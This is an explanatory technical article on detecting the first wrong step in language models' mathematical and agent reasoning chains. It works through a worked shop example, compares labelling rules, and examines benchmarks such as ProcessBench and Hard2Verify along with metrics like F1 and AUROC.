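# Finding the first wrong step in a model's reasoning, and measuring how well detectors do it

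## What counts as the first wrong step

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. This reasoning, divided into numbered steps, is called a chain. First-error detection means finding the earliest wrong step in a chain, or reporting that every step is right. Researchers use it to train models on their reasoning as well as their results, to check solutions when no answer key is available, and to find where a failed solution went wrong. Checking only the final answer is not enough, because a chain can contain a mistake and still end on the right number.

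Take this problem: a shop has four boxes of 12 pens and three boxes of 15 pencils, and two customers take 10 items each. How many items are left? A model writes:

- Step 0: Four boxes of 12 pens hold 48 pens.
- Step 1: Three boxes of 15 pencils hold 35 pencils.
- Step 2: So the shop has 48 pens and 35 pencils.
- Step 3: That makes 83 items in all.
- Step 4: Two customers taking 10 items each take 20 items.
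- Step 5: 83 − 20 = 63, so 63 items are left.

3 × 15 is 45, so step 1 is wrong and the right answer is 73. The arithmetic in every later step is correct, but steps 2, 3 and 5 carry the error forward. Step 4 doesn't depend on it.

### The task, and what "wrong" means in it

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), a benchmark of mathematical solutions with human labels, defines the task formally. Given a problem P and a solution S = (s₀, …, sₙ₋₁), the detector returns an index i from {−1, 0, …, n−1}. An index of 0 or more is the position of the earliest wrong step, and −1 means that no step is wrong. The shop chain has six steps, so there are seven possible outputs, of which 1 is correct.

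Labelling rules differ over what counts as "wrong". Zheng and colleagues count false calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts, but count a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) is stricter. Its labels come from translating each step into Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, and they mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if its claim is true. A verifier trained on such labels should flag earlier steps than ProcessBench's annotators do. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of flags placed before the annotators' step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in rules explains most of its verifier's gap on ProcessBench, but says it has not tested this. Translation errors may also contribute. In one of the paper's examples, a step uses the true fact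 that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but is labelled an error because the Lean translation misnames the library lemma. Labels like that would teach a verifier to flag sound steps too.

Mistakes that a model later repairs are also hard to classify. Suppose the shop chain had continued after step 1 with "Wait, three fifteens are 45" and had ended on 73. *OPV* (2025) trains and tests verifiers for long chains, and its instructions count a step that looks wrong as correct if a later revision corrects it, so the answer becomes −1. *InT* (2026) looks for the first "critical" error, one that disrupts the current line of reasoning and that no later step corrects or disputes. Applying either rule requires the whole chain. A detector given only the text up to step 1 cannot take a later repair into account, and it would be marked wrong for flagging a plainly false sum.

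### Where one step ends and the next begins

The index also depends on how the chain is divided into steps. Merging steps 0 and 1 into a single sentence about pens and pencils moves the first error to step 0. Splitting step 1 into "There are three boxes of 15 pencils" and "3 × 15 = 35" moves it to step 2. The reasoning is the same in all three versions, but a detector that outputs 1 is correct only for the original.

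Some researchers control where each step ends when they generate the chains. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had their model write one step at a time, stopping at each line break. Dividing the steps was harder for Zheng and colleagues because their solutions came from twelve models that formatted text differently. Some models put a blank line after every fragment, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. It altered the wording in under 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers discarded those whose final answer had changed.

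Step boundaries are even vaguer outside mathematics. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, also uses a language model to split the reasoning into steps. The prompt tells the model to copy the text verbatim, aim for 5 to 12 steps in most cases, and avoid steps shorter than about 80 characters unless the reasoning move really is that small. Every step of the shop chain is shorter than that, so a model following this guidance might well merge some of them. The number of steps in a chain and the position of its error therefore depend partly on how the text is split, which matters for any score that a detector can raise by using either one.

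### The steps after the first error

Whether step 3 is wrong is debatable, because the sum 48 + 35 = 83 is right but the shop does not have 83 items. Zheng and colleagues give a similar case, in which a solution finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. They consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so they ask only for the earliest error. Tyen and colleagues had their annotators stop at the first wrong step for the same reason.

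There is some evidence that language models also have trouble classifying these steps. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort steps into correct ones, ones with a mistake of their own, and ones that only inherit a mistake. On grade-school solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognised 48% of the steps with their own mistake and 13% of those with an inherited one when given the full chain up to each step. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and disputed 5 error labels, far too few to account for the gap.

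An evaluation that scores every step still has to do something with steps 2 to 5, and researchers have settled on three treatments.

**Counting every later step as wrong** gives cumulative labels. The practice goes back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), whose annotators marked the first major mistake. Every step before it was labelled "correct", and every step from there on "incorrect". The labels were used to train a model to predict whether all the steps so far are correct, and after the mistake in step 1 the answer stays no. They become misleading when read as verdicts on single steps, which is why the label on step 4 looks absurd. Because the incorrect steps always fill the end of the chain, a step's number alone also gives some information about its label.

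First-error-only labels keep the first wrong step and exclude the later ones from the evaluation. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) uses these labels to check its main results. The concern is that after a chain goes wrong, its later steps often become trivially inconsistent with correct reasoning, so a detector could score well on them and still miss the first error.

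**One option is to judge each step by its own inference.** Teachers who mark with "error carried forward" do this when they give credit for correct work on a wrong number. Under that practice, only step 1 of the shop chain is wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, explicitly rejects this practice. It counts any step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect, because a competition gives full marks only to a solution that is right throughout. Read literally, this rule still doesn't make step 4 incorrect, because step 4 doesn't derive from anything false.

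Mukherjee and colleagues make "derives from" precise by defining a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could verify it. Step 2 has steps 0 and 1 as premises, step 3 has step 2, step 4 has none, and step 5 has steps 3 and 4. The procedure first finds these links, then checks each step for its own mistakes, and finally follows the links forward. A step with its own mistake is a native error, and a step that is valid in itself but has at least one incorrect premise is an accumulation error.

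*AudioProcessBench* uses a different rule. A later step that only restates the current position counts as correct, even if the position is false. A later step is wrong if it takes the earlier error as a factual premise and uses it, for instance, to support an intermediate conclusion or reach the final answer. Step 2 therefore counts as correct and step 3 as wrong. An annotator could dispute the label for step 2, since that step asserts that the shop has 35 pencils.

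| Step | Cumulative | First-error-only | Premise-based | Audio benchmark's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: 48 pens | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 1: 35 pencils | wrong | wrong | native error | wrong |
| 2: 48 pens and 35 pencils | wrong | dropped | accumulation error | correct |
| 3: 83 items | wrong | dropped | accumulation error | wrong |
| 4: 20 items taken | wrong | dropped | correct | correct |
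| 5: 63 left | wrong | dropped | accumulation error | wrong |

The first error is step 1 in every column, which is a good argument for making it the target. The share of wrong steps, however, depends on the labeling rule. It is five in six under cumulative labels, one in two under first-error-only labels, four in six if accumulation errors count as wrong, and three in six under the audio rule. With error carried forward, it would be one in six. Any score that pools all the steps therefore also depends on the rule, so two studies can report the same metric on the same chains while measuring different things.

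Uesato and colleagues define a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. An invalid step states something false or infers something that does not follow. A step is unrecoverable if continuations sampled from that point almost never reach the right answer. Step 1 is invalid, but a model that rechecked its sums could recover from it. A step that commits the solution to a hopeless method may be unrecoverable without stating anything false.

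### Detectors, and how scores become an index

Four kinds of detector appear in this literature. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to read a chain and identify its first error. A process reward model is trained to score each step, either for its correctness or for how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A probe is a small classifier that works on hidden states, the language model's internal activations as it processes a step. Uncertainty scores need no step labels. Researchers compute them from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, on the theory that uncertainty is higher where the model errs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tests several uncertainty scores and two probes that use the averaged hidden state of each step. The paper's own detector is similar to a probe, but it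 classifies a step from the structure of a graph that traces which internal components influenced one another while the model produced the step.

Judges differ in how much of the chain they see. Zheng and colleagues show them the whole solution and ask for the index of the first wrong step. With one of the prompts in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions, the judge sees neither the later steps nor the reference answer. It must decide whether the current step is the first to introduce a genuine error, and it is told to assume that someone has already checked the earlier steps. If a judge accepts step 1 of the shop chain and then makes this assumption, it has no reason to object to any later step.

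A judge can return an index directly. The other three kinds return a score for each step, and the usual way to turn those scores into one answer is the first-crossing rule. If eₖ is the error score of step k and τ is a threshold, the prediction is the smallest k with eₖ ≥ τ, or −1 if no step reaches the threshold. Many process reward models score correctness instead of error, and for those Pandit and colleagues take the first step whose score falls below the threshold. Tyen and colleagues use a yes-or-no version with judges, asking about each step separately and taking the first "No".

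Suppose a detector gives the six steps of the shop chain error scores of 0.05, 0.40, 0.20, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.70. With τ = 0.3 the rule returns step 1, the right answer, although steps 3 and 5 have higher scores. With τ = 0.5 it returns step 3, and with τ = 0.8 it returns −1. The same scores give different answers at different thresholds, so an exact-index result always describes a detector together with its threshold.

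The rule is harder to satisfy on long chains. If a detector wrongly flags each correct step with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the probability that it flags nothing in a flawless chain is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, for six steps and about 0.36 for twenty. Tyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they moved from one question per chain to a written check of every step. Accuracy on chains without mistakes fell considerably, and they suspected that each extra call gave the model another chance to find a mistake that was not there.

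### Where the task came from

Researchers first collected human step labels to train models. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems. Six months later, in May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems from the competition mathematics dataset MATH. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The negative label covered both incorrect and unreasonable steps, so the first negative step might not contain a false statement.

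For about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. Lightman and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with training on final answers alone. Both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and step labels that stop there add only its location. Stopping early also kept labelling costs down. But it makes the data awkward to reuse as a test, because the first error in a truncated chain is always the last step. Zheng and colleagues counted 90 complete solutions in PRM800K's test data that could be used for finding first errors.

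BIG-Bench Mistake, an early test of whether models can find mistakes in reasoning, was built by Tyen and colleagues from 2,186 chains on five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. The mistakes were easy to see. On four of the tasks, annotators without special knowledge agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, gave the exact location of the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.87% of cases. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) ran the same benchmark on models trained to reason at length and concluded that they have begun to identify errors of this kind.

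## Benchmarks labelled by people, and exact-step accuracy

The annotators of BIG-Bench Mistake rarely disagreed, because anyone can check whether a list of words is in alphabetical order. Competition mathematics is harder to check. For ProcessBench, which appeared in December 2024, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and made them pass an exam first. The annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions and told them to still check every model-written step.

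### How ProcessBench got its labels

ProcessBench contains 3,400 chains. The problems come from the test sets of four public datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the chains. Zheng and colleagues balanced the chains by final answer, with 200 right and 200 wrong for GSM8K and 500 of each for each of the other three datasets.

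Three annotators marked each chain. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, stopping as soon as three people had given the same answer. They discarded the chain if no three of the five annotators agreed, which happened for about 30% of chains. They also discarded the under 1% of chains in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators found no error.

| Problems | Chains with an error | Chains without | Right answers reached through a wrong step | First three annotators agreed (with error / without) |
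|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 66.7% / 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 59.4% / 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 52.8% / 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 47.8% / 80.1% |

On Omni-MATH, more than half of the chains with a right answer contain a wrong step. Checking only the final answer would pass all of them, which is the best argument for paying people to read the reasoning. That reading is hard, as the last column shows. Annotators agree less as the problems get harder, and much less on chains with an error, where they have to pick the same step as well as agree that there is an error.

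First errors tend to come early. Many fall in steps 0 to 3 on GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 on the two olympiad sets, where chains average between seven and nine steps. Chains with an error are also slightly longer than those without (8.6 steps versus 7.4 on Omni-MATH).

### The F1 score

Let *a* be the share of erroneous chains for which a detector returns exactly the annotated step, and let *c* be the share of correct chains for which it returns −1. ProcessBench's main score is the harmonic mean of the two:

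F1 = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

A detector with *a* = 40% and *c* = 80% has an F1 of 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 = 53.3%. The ordinary average would be 60%. The harmonic mean is always nearer to the lower of the two accuracies, and it is zero if either is zero. A detector that always answers "no error" has *c* = 100% and *a* = 0, so its F1 is zero. Its plain accuracy would be 34.7%, because 1,179 of the 3,400 chains are correct. A detector that always names a step also has an F1 of zero, but one that mixes the two answers can score above zero without reading the chains.

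This F1 differs from the usual one, which combines precision and recall. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula for Hard2Verify and call it "balanced F1" to avoid confusion. Each accuracy is a share of its own group of chains, so the proportion of erroneous chains in a dataset does not by itself affect the score.

The formula does affect which improvements raise F1 most. The slope of F1 is 2*c*²/(*a* + *c*)² with respect to *a* and 2*a*²/(*a* + *c*)² with respect to *c*, so a small gain in accuracy on erroneous chains raises F1 (*c*/*a*)² times as much as an equal gain on correct ones. The ratio is four for the detector with 40% accuracy on erroneous chains and 80% on correct ones. A lenient detector can therefore raise its F1 by objecting more often, even if many of the new objections are wrong.

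Low scores can also have opposite causes. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an F1 of 10.9 because it accepts only 6.2% of the correct chains, though it finds 44.4% of the errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct has an F1 of 14.3 because it finds only 7.7% of the errors, though it accepts every correct chain.

### Missed errors, wrong locations and false alarms

On the shop chain, a detector that returns −1 misses the error, and one that returns 3 puts it at the wrong step. Both answers lower *a* equally, though the second at least warns the user that something is wrong. A detector that flags a step in a correct chain raises a false alarm, which lowers *c*.

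Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, study the balance between missed errors and false alarms in judges. They call a judge's general readiness to reject steps its strictness. With the standard prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B is right on 58.4% of the erroneous MATH chains and 83.0% of the correct ones. That is about 247 failures on erroneous chains and 69 false alarms, so false alarms make up 22% of its mistakes. The other 78% are missed errors and wrong locations, which the two accuracies do not separate.

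The judge seems to have missed some errors because it didn't check the steps at all. In one chain, a step simplifies x − 16 + 100 − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. The judge copied the faulty arithmetic into its comment and marked the step correct. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the judge's verdict was fixed before it began writing the comment.

To test this, they had the model check each erroneous chain 16 times and kept the chains that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. They took the hidden state at the paragraph break just before each comment on the wrong step, averaged these states separately for acceptances and rejections, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to the hidden states during new checks made the model stricter. At the best setting they tried, it missed 33.3% fewer errors on MATH. A vector built the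 same way from correct chains made the model more lenient and cut false alarms by 56.5%.

But applying either vector to every chain improves one accuracy and lowers the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a probe to estimate whether each chain is correct, and used the estimate to choose the vector. This raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3.

Prompts can also change how strict a detector is. On Hard2Verify, telling Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode to act as a "strict, reliable math grader" and giving it more structured instructions raised *a* from 12.8% to 18.0% and lowered *c* from 94.0% to 78.6%. F1 rose from 22.4 to 29.1, even though accuracy fell about three times as much on correct solutions as it rose on erroneous ones.

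### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 because they thought existing tests were too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended tasks such as proofs. The benchmark contains 200 of these solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Labelling took over 500 hours, and each annotation went through three rounds of review. To be marked correct, a step has to be justified as well as true. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held in general. The annotators marked the step wrong, while the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

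The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the verifier labels every step as correct or incorrect. The second uses those labels to judge the whole solution, which counts as wrong if any step is labelled incorrect. In the third, the verifier identifies the first incorrect step directly, but the first step labelled incorrect in the first task can also serve as the answer.

Comparing the whole-solution verdict with the index taken from the same step labels separates missed errors from wrong locations. On a correct solution, both are right only if the verifier flags nothing. On an erroneous one, the verdict needs a flag anywhere, but the index needs the first flag to be on the right step. The gap between the two accuracies is the share of wrong locations. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean of *a* and *c* for each task, and these two figures are enough to solve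 for both. The results fit whole numbers of solutions, 42 correct and 158 erroneous:

| Verifier | False alarms (of 42) | Missed errors (of 158) | Wrong location (of 158) | Exact step (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 41 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 15 | 62 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 | 32 | 45 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 65 | 55 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 126 | 22 | 10 |

Pandit and colleagues say weak verifiers score poorly because they accept nearly every step. That fits GPT-4.1, which misses 80% of the errors. GPT-5, by contrast, flags 94% of the erroneous solutions but correctly locates the first error in only 68% of them. For someone deciding whether to trust a proof, GPT-5 is much better than its exact-step score suggests.

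GPT-5 gets an F1 of 69.7 when asked directly for the index and 75.7 when the index comes from its step labels. The difference is larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.5 against 62.8), while Seed-OSS-36B does better when asked directly (45.2 against 33.6). Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a capable model inspect each one more closely. The counts only partly support this. With step labels, Gemini locates 81 errors exactly instead of 83, so its whole gain comes from false alarms, which fall from 20 to 8. Seed-OSS-36B also raises fewer false alarms, 1 instead of 5, but its exact hits drop from 48 to 32. Both models became more lenient, which helped Gemini because it had been raising too many false alarms. GPT-5 improved on both measures, with 107 hits instead of 99 and 6 false alarms instead of 9. But there are only 42 correct solutions, so each false alarm changes *c* by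 2.4 points, and a difference of three false alarms is weak evidence.

Pandit and colleagues also set the baseline for random guessing too high. They put it at 50, which is right for a yes-or-no verdict but not for the index of the first wrong step. A rule that answers "no error" half the time and otherwise picks one of about nine steps at random would find around 5% of the errors, for an F1 of about 10. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 37.3, well above that, although the paper describes it as significantly below random guessing.

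### Step accuracy and first-error accuracy in agents

A detector can label most steps correctly and still misidentify the first error. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both abilities on tool-using agents, which are language models that search the web, run commands or call other software. Annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 records of these agents' work as correct, neutral or wrong. After an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask.

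Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the detector and the annotators agree. First-error accuracy is the share of records in which they identify the same first wrong step, or agree that there is none. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in thinking mode, has a step accuracy of 81.6% and a first-error accuracy of 65.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the consequences of a mistake are easier to recognise than the mistake itself.

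That may be true, but the gap is not enough to show it. To name the first error, a detector must also avoid flagging any earlier step, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the record. First-error accuracy could therefore be far below step accuracy even if causes and consequences were equally easy to spot. Other differences between the two measures raise first-error accuracy relative to step accuracy. Confusing a neutral step with a correct one lowers only step accuracy, and a detector that always answers "no error" gets credit for every error-free record, whereas its F1 on ProcessBench would be zero. Fan and colleagues write that first-error accuracy is consistently lower than step accuracy, but for LLaMA-3.2-3B it is higher, at 37.5% against 35.3%.

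Step accuracy and first-error accuracy correlate strongly across models (r = 0.90), but a detector with higher step accuracy can still be worse at finding where an agent first went wrong. On the records from BFCL, a test of multi-turn tool use, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview without thinking leads GPT-5.2-Chat on step accuracy, 77.6% to 71.6%, but trails it on first-error accuracy, 40.8% to 58.0%.

### Whether the benchmarks still separate detectors

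In the original ProcessBench results, from December 2024, the publicly available process reward models had average scores between 26.6 and 42.1 across the four datasets. One that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of PRM800K reached 56.5. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 61.9, compared with 71.5 for the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and 87.9 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. By October 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had raised the best result for a process reward model to 78.3.

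Researchers in 2026 mostly use ProcessBench to compare small open models, and it still works for that. With the steering method of Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B reaches 29.7 and Qwen3-8B reaches 72.3. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, report 65.8 for a process reward model built on Qwen3-4B. For each step, their model estimates the probability that it breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier error. Removing the repair estimate lowers the score by only 1.3 points. *GPRM* (2026) introduces another process reward model and also evaluates it on ProcessBench.

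Comparisons between papers can mislead, because the way a judge produces its answer can affect its score as much as the choice of model. QwQ-32B-Preview's score of 71.5 came from a majority vote over eight samples. With one answer per chain, generated by always taking the most probable next word, it averages 49.1.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) cites ProcessBench as evidence that finding process errors is difficult even for strong process reward models and judges. o1-mini's result had already made that claim doubtful for judges in 2024. The scores of small open models cannot show how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform. Because o1-mini left little room for improvement, ProcessBench can probably do little to distinguish those models.

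Hard2Verify leaves more room for improvement. Llama-3.3-70B scores 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Steering raises FARE-20B, an open model fine-tuned to evaluate answers, from 41.5 to 51.1. That is the best result in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 study, but it is still well below GPT-5's 69.7 from October 2025. The benchmark clearly separates these models, but with 200 solutions it cannot reliably rank detectors that differ by a few points.

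### How far annotators limit the score

Even a perfect detector loses points wherever the label is wrong. The agreement figures for ProcessBench suggest that o1-mini was already close to human performance. For every chain kept in the benchmark, exactly three annotators gave the final label, and any others who marked the chain gave a different answer. On Omni-MATH, about 79% of individual judgements on erroneous chains therefore matched the final label, as did about 92% of those on correct chains. A detector with these accuracies would have an F1 of 85. The same calculation gives an average of 88.5 across all four datasets, close to o1-mini's 87.9.

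The comparison favours the annotators because their own votes helped decide the labels, the most disputed chains had been removed, and they had seen reference solutions. A detector could still score above 88.5, since the majority of a panel is usually more reliable than one member, and a detector could agree with that majority more often than an individual annotator does. Above that level, though, a gain of two or three points may come as much from matching the panel's habits or errors as from better checking. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be inaccurate, particularly on the olympiad problems.

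Discarding disputed chains makes the labels more reliable but the test less representative. If two experts can each defend a different step as the first error, the chain was probably left out of ProcessBench, though a detector in use would still have to handle it. Hard2Verify relies on review instead of a vote. Some of GPT-5's 41 wrong locations may be on chains where the annotators could reasonably have chosen another step.

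The best detector comes even closer to human agreement on the agent labels. Two annotators labelled each record in AgentProcessBench and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.767. The annotators had seen labels suggested by three language models, so Fan and colleagues checked whether this had influenced the result by having a separate group label 100 of the records without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. The researchers take this to mean that the suggestions mainly made the work easier, but the five-point drop could also mean that the suggestions pulled the first group towards the same answers. Either way, the best detector's step accuracy of 81.6% is less than three points below the second group's agreement with the original labels on that sample.

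An index also doesn't record why the step is wrong. A judge that objects to step 1 of the shop chain because of its wording gets full credit on ProcessBench. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of proof generation and verification, has grading instructions that include checking whether the verifier's reasons agree with the reference ones. The instructions also distinguish the first fatal error, which breaks the proof as a whole, from recoverable errors before it. A verifier can get credit for noticing an early slip without treating it as the point where the proof failed.

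## What AUROC and AUPRC measure when steps are pooled

Many researchers pool the steps of all chains and measure how well a detector's scores separate wrong steps from correct ones, usually with AUROC and AUPRC, instead of choosing a threshold and predicting the index of the first wrong step. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, for example, uses both to evaluate confidence scores for single steps. Both measures depend on which steps are in the pool, and a detector can do well on either without checking any reasoning.

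### AUROC as a comparison of pairs

Draw one wrong step and one correct step at random from the pool, and let X be the error score of the wrong step and Y that of the correct one. Then

AUROC = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step scores higher than a randomly chosen correct step, with ties counted as half. It is 1 when every wrong step scores higher than every correct step, exactly 0.5 when all scores are the same, and about 0.5 when scores are random. The curve plots the share of wrong steps flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of correct steps flagged (the false positive rate) as the threshold is gradually lowered from above the highest score.

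The detector in the earlier example scored the six steps of the shop chain 0.05, 0.40, 0.20, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.70. Under cumulative labels, only step 0 is correct, and it has the lowest score, so AUROC is 5/5 = 1. With error carried forward, the scores are the same but only step 1 is wrong. Its score of 0.40 is higher than those of steps 0, 2 and 4 but lower than those of steps 3 and 5, so AUROC is 3/5 = 0.6.

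AUROC covers the whole ranking, including parts that nobody may ever use. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, make this precise. They had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from GSM8K and MATH and then judge their own answers. Their unit is the whole answer, but the mathematics is the same for steps. Suppose a reviewer checks a share m of the answers, starting with the most suspicious, and catches a share R(m) of all the errors. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, the average of R(m) over every m from 0 to 1 is

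π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC

AUROC gives as much weight to a reviewer who checks 80% of the answers as to one who checks 5%. On GSM8K, the judge built on Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.873 and a probe on the same model had 0.858, a difference too small to show which is better. But a person with time to review only 5% of the answers would have caught 40.2% of the errors using the probe's ranking and 30.8% using the judge's.

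Pooling also discards which steps belong to the same chain. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) proves that two scores can both have a perfect step AUROC and still leave different amounts of usable text at the start of a chain.

### Why a yes/no verdict scores lower than a graded score

Some judges answer only "correct" or "wrong" for each step. Code these verdicts as 0 and 1, and let TPR be the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and TNR the share of correct steps that it accepts. A random pair is ranked correctly with probability TPR × TNR, when the judge flags the wrong step and accepts the correct one. The pair is tied if the judge flags both or accepts both, which has probability TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR. Ties count half, so

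AUROC = TPR × TNR + ½ [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR] = ½ (TPR + TNR)

When a judge only labels each step correct or wrong, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on wrong steps and its accuracy on correct ones. A judge that flags 80% of the wrong steps and accepts 90% of the correct ones has an AUROC of 0.85. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for a two-valued score, (1 + D)/2, where D is the rate at which correct answers get the higher value minus the rate at which wrong answers do.

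A graded score could match a verdict's two accuracies at one threshold and still get a higher AUROC, because it also ranks steps within the flagged group and within the accepted group, where the verdict leaves every pair tied. Comparing the AUROC of a judge's verdicts with that of a probe or a process reward model therefore puts the judge at a disadvantage that may be unrelated to how well it identifies wrong steps.

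Gulati and Wunder measured this disadvantage. A language model produces a verdict by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so they divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This graded score, p(YES), comes from the same reading of the answer as the verdict. They also trained a probe on the model's internal activations at that point.

| Model and problems | Yes/no verdict | p(YES) | Gap | Probe |
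|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.145 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.291 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.152 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.220 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.234 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.174 | 0.865 |

The second row shows how badly a comparison with verdicts can mislead. The probe seems to have an advantage of 0.276 over Qwen2.5 when the comparison uses Qwen2.5's verdicts, but it is slightly behind when the comparison uses p(YES). For 1,260 of the 1,319 answers in that row, p(YES) was within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so most of the judge's scores look like plain verdicts, but the small differences between them evidently still determine much of the ranking.

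Researchers can usually avoid the problem by calculating p(YES). A commercial service that returns only the 20 most probable next words gives enough information to do this, and the restriction changed AUROC by less than 0.0001 in this study. If a judge gives only verdicts, researchers can still compare it fairly with a graded detector by setting a threshold on the detector's scores and comparing balanced accuracies.

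### A detector that outputs only the step number

The following example is made up. Four chains have four steps each. The first error is at step 1 in chain A, step 2 in B, step 3 in C and step 4 in D. The detector never sees the text and gives each step a score equal to its step number.

| Step number | First errors | Steps after a first error | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
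| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

With cumulative labels, 10 steps count as wrong and 6 as correct, which gives 60 pairs of a wrong step and a correct one. The two wrong steps numbered 2 score higher than the three correct steps numbered 1 (6 pairs). The three wrong steps numbered 3 score higher than the five correct steps numbered 1 or 2 (15 pairs), and the four numbered 4 score higher than all six correct steps (24 pairs). The wrong step scores higher in 45 pairs in total. Another 10 pairs are tied because both steps have the same number, and each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is 50/60, or 0.83.

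First-error-only labels reduce this advantage but don't remove it. Only 4 steps are now labeled wrong, giving 24 pairs of a wrong step and a correct one. The detector scores the wrong step higher in 14 pairs and ties in 6. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The remaining advantage comes from the correct steps, which are concentrated at low step numbers because each chain contributes none after its first error.

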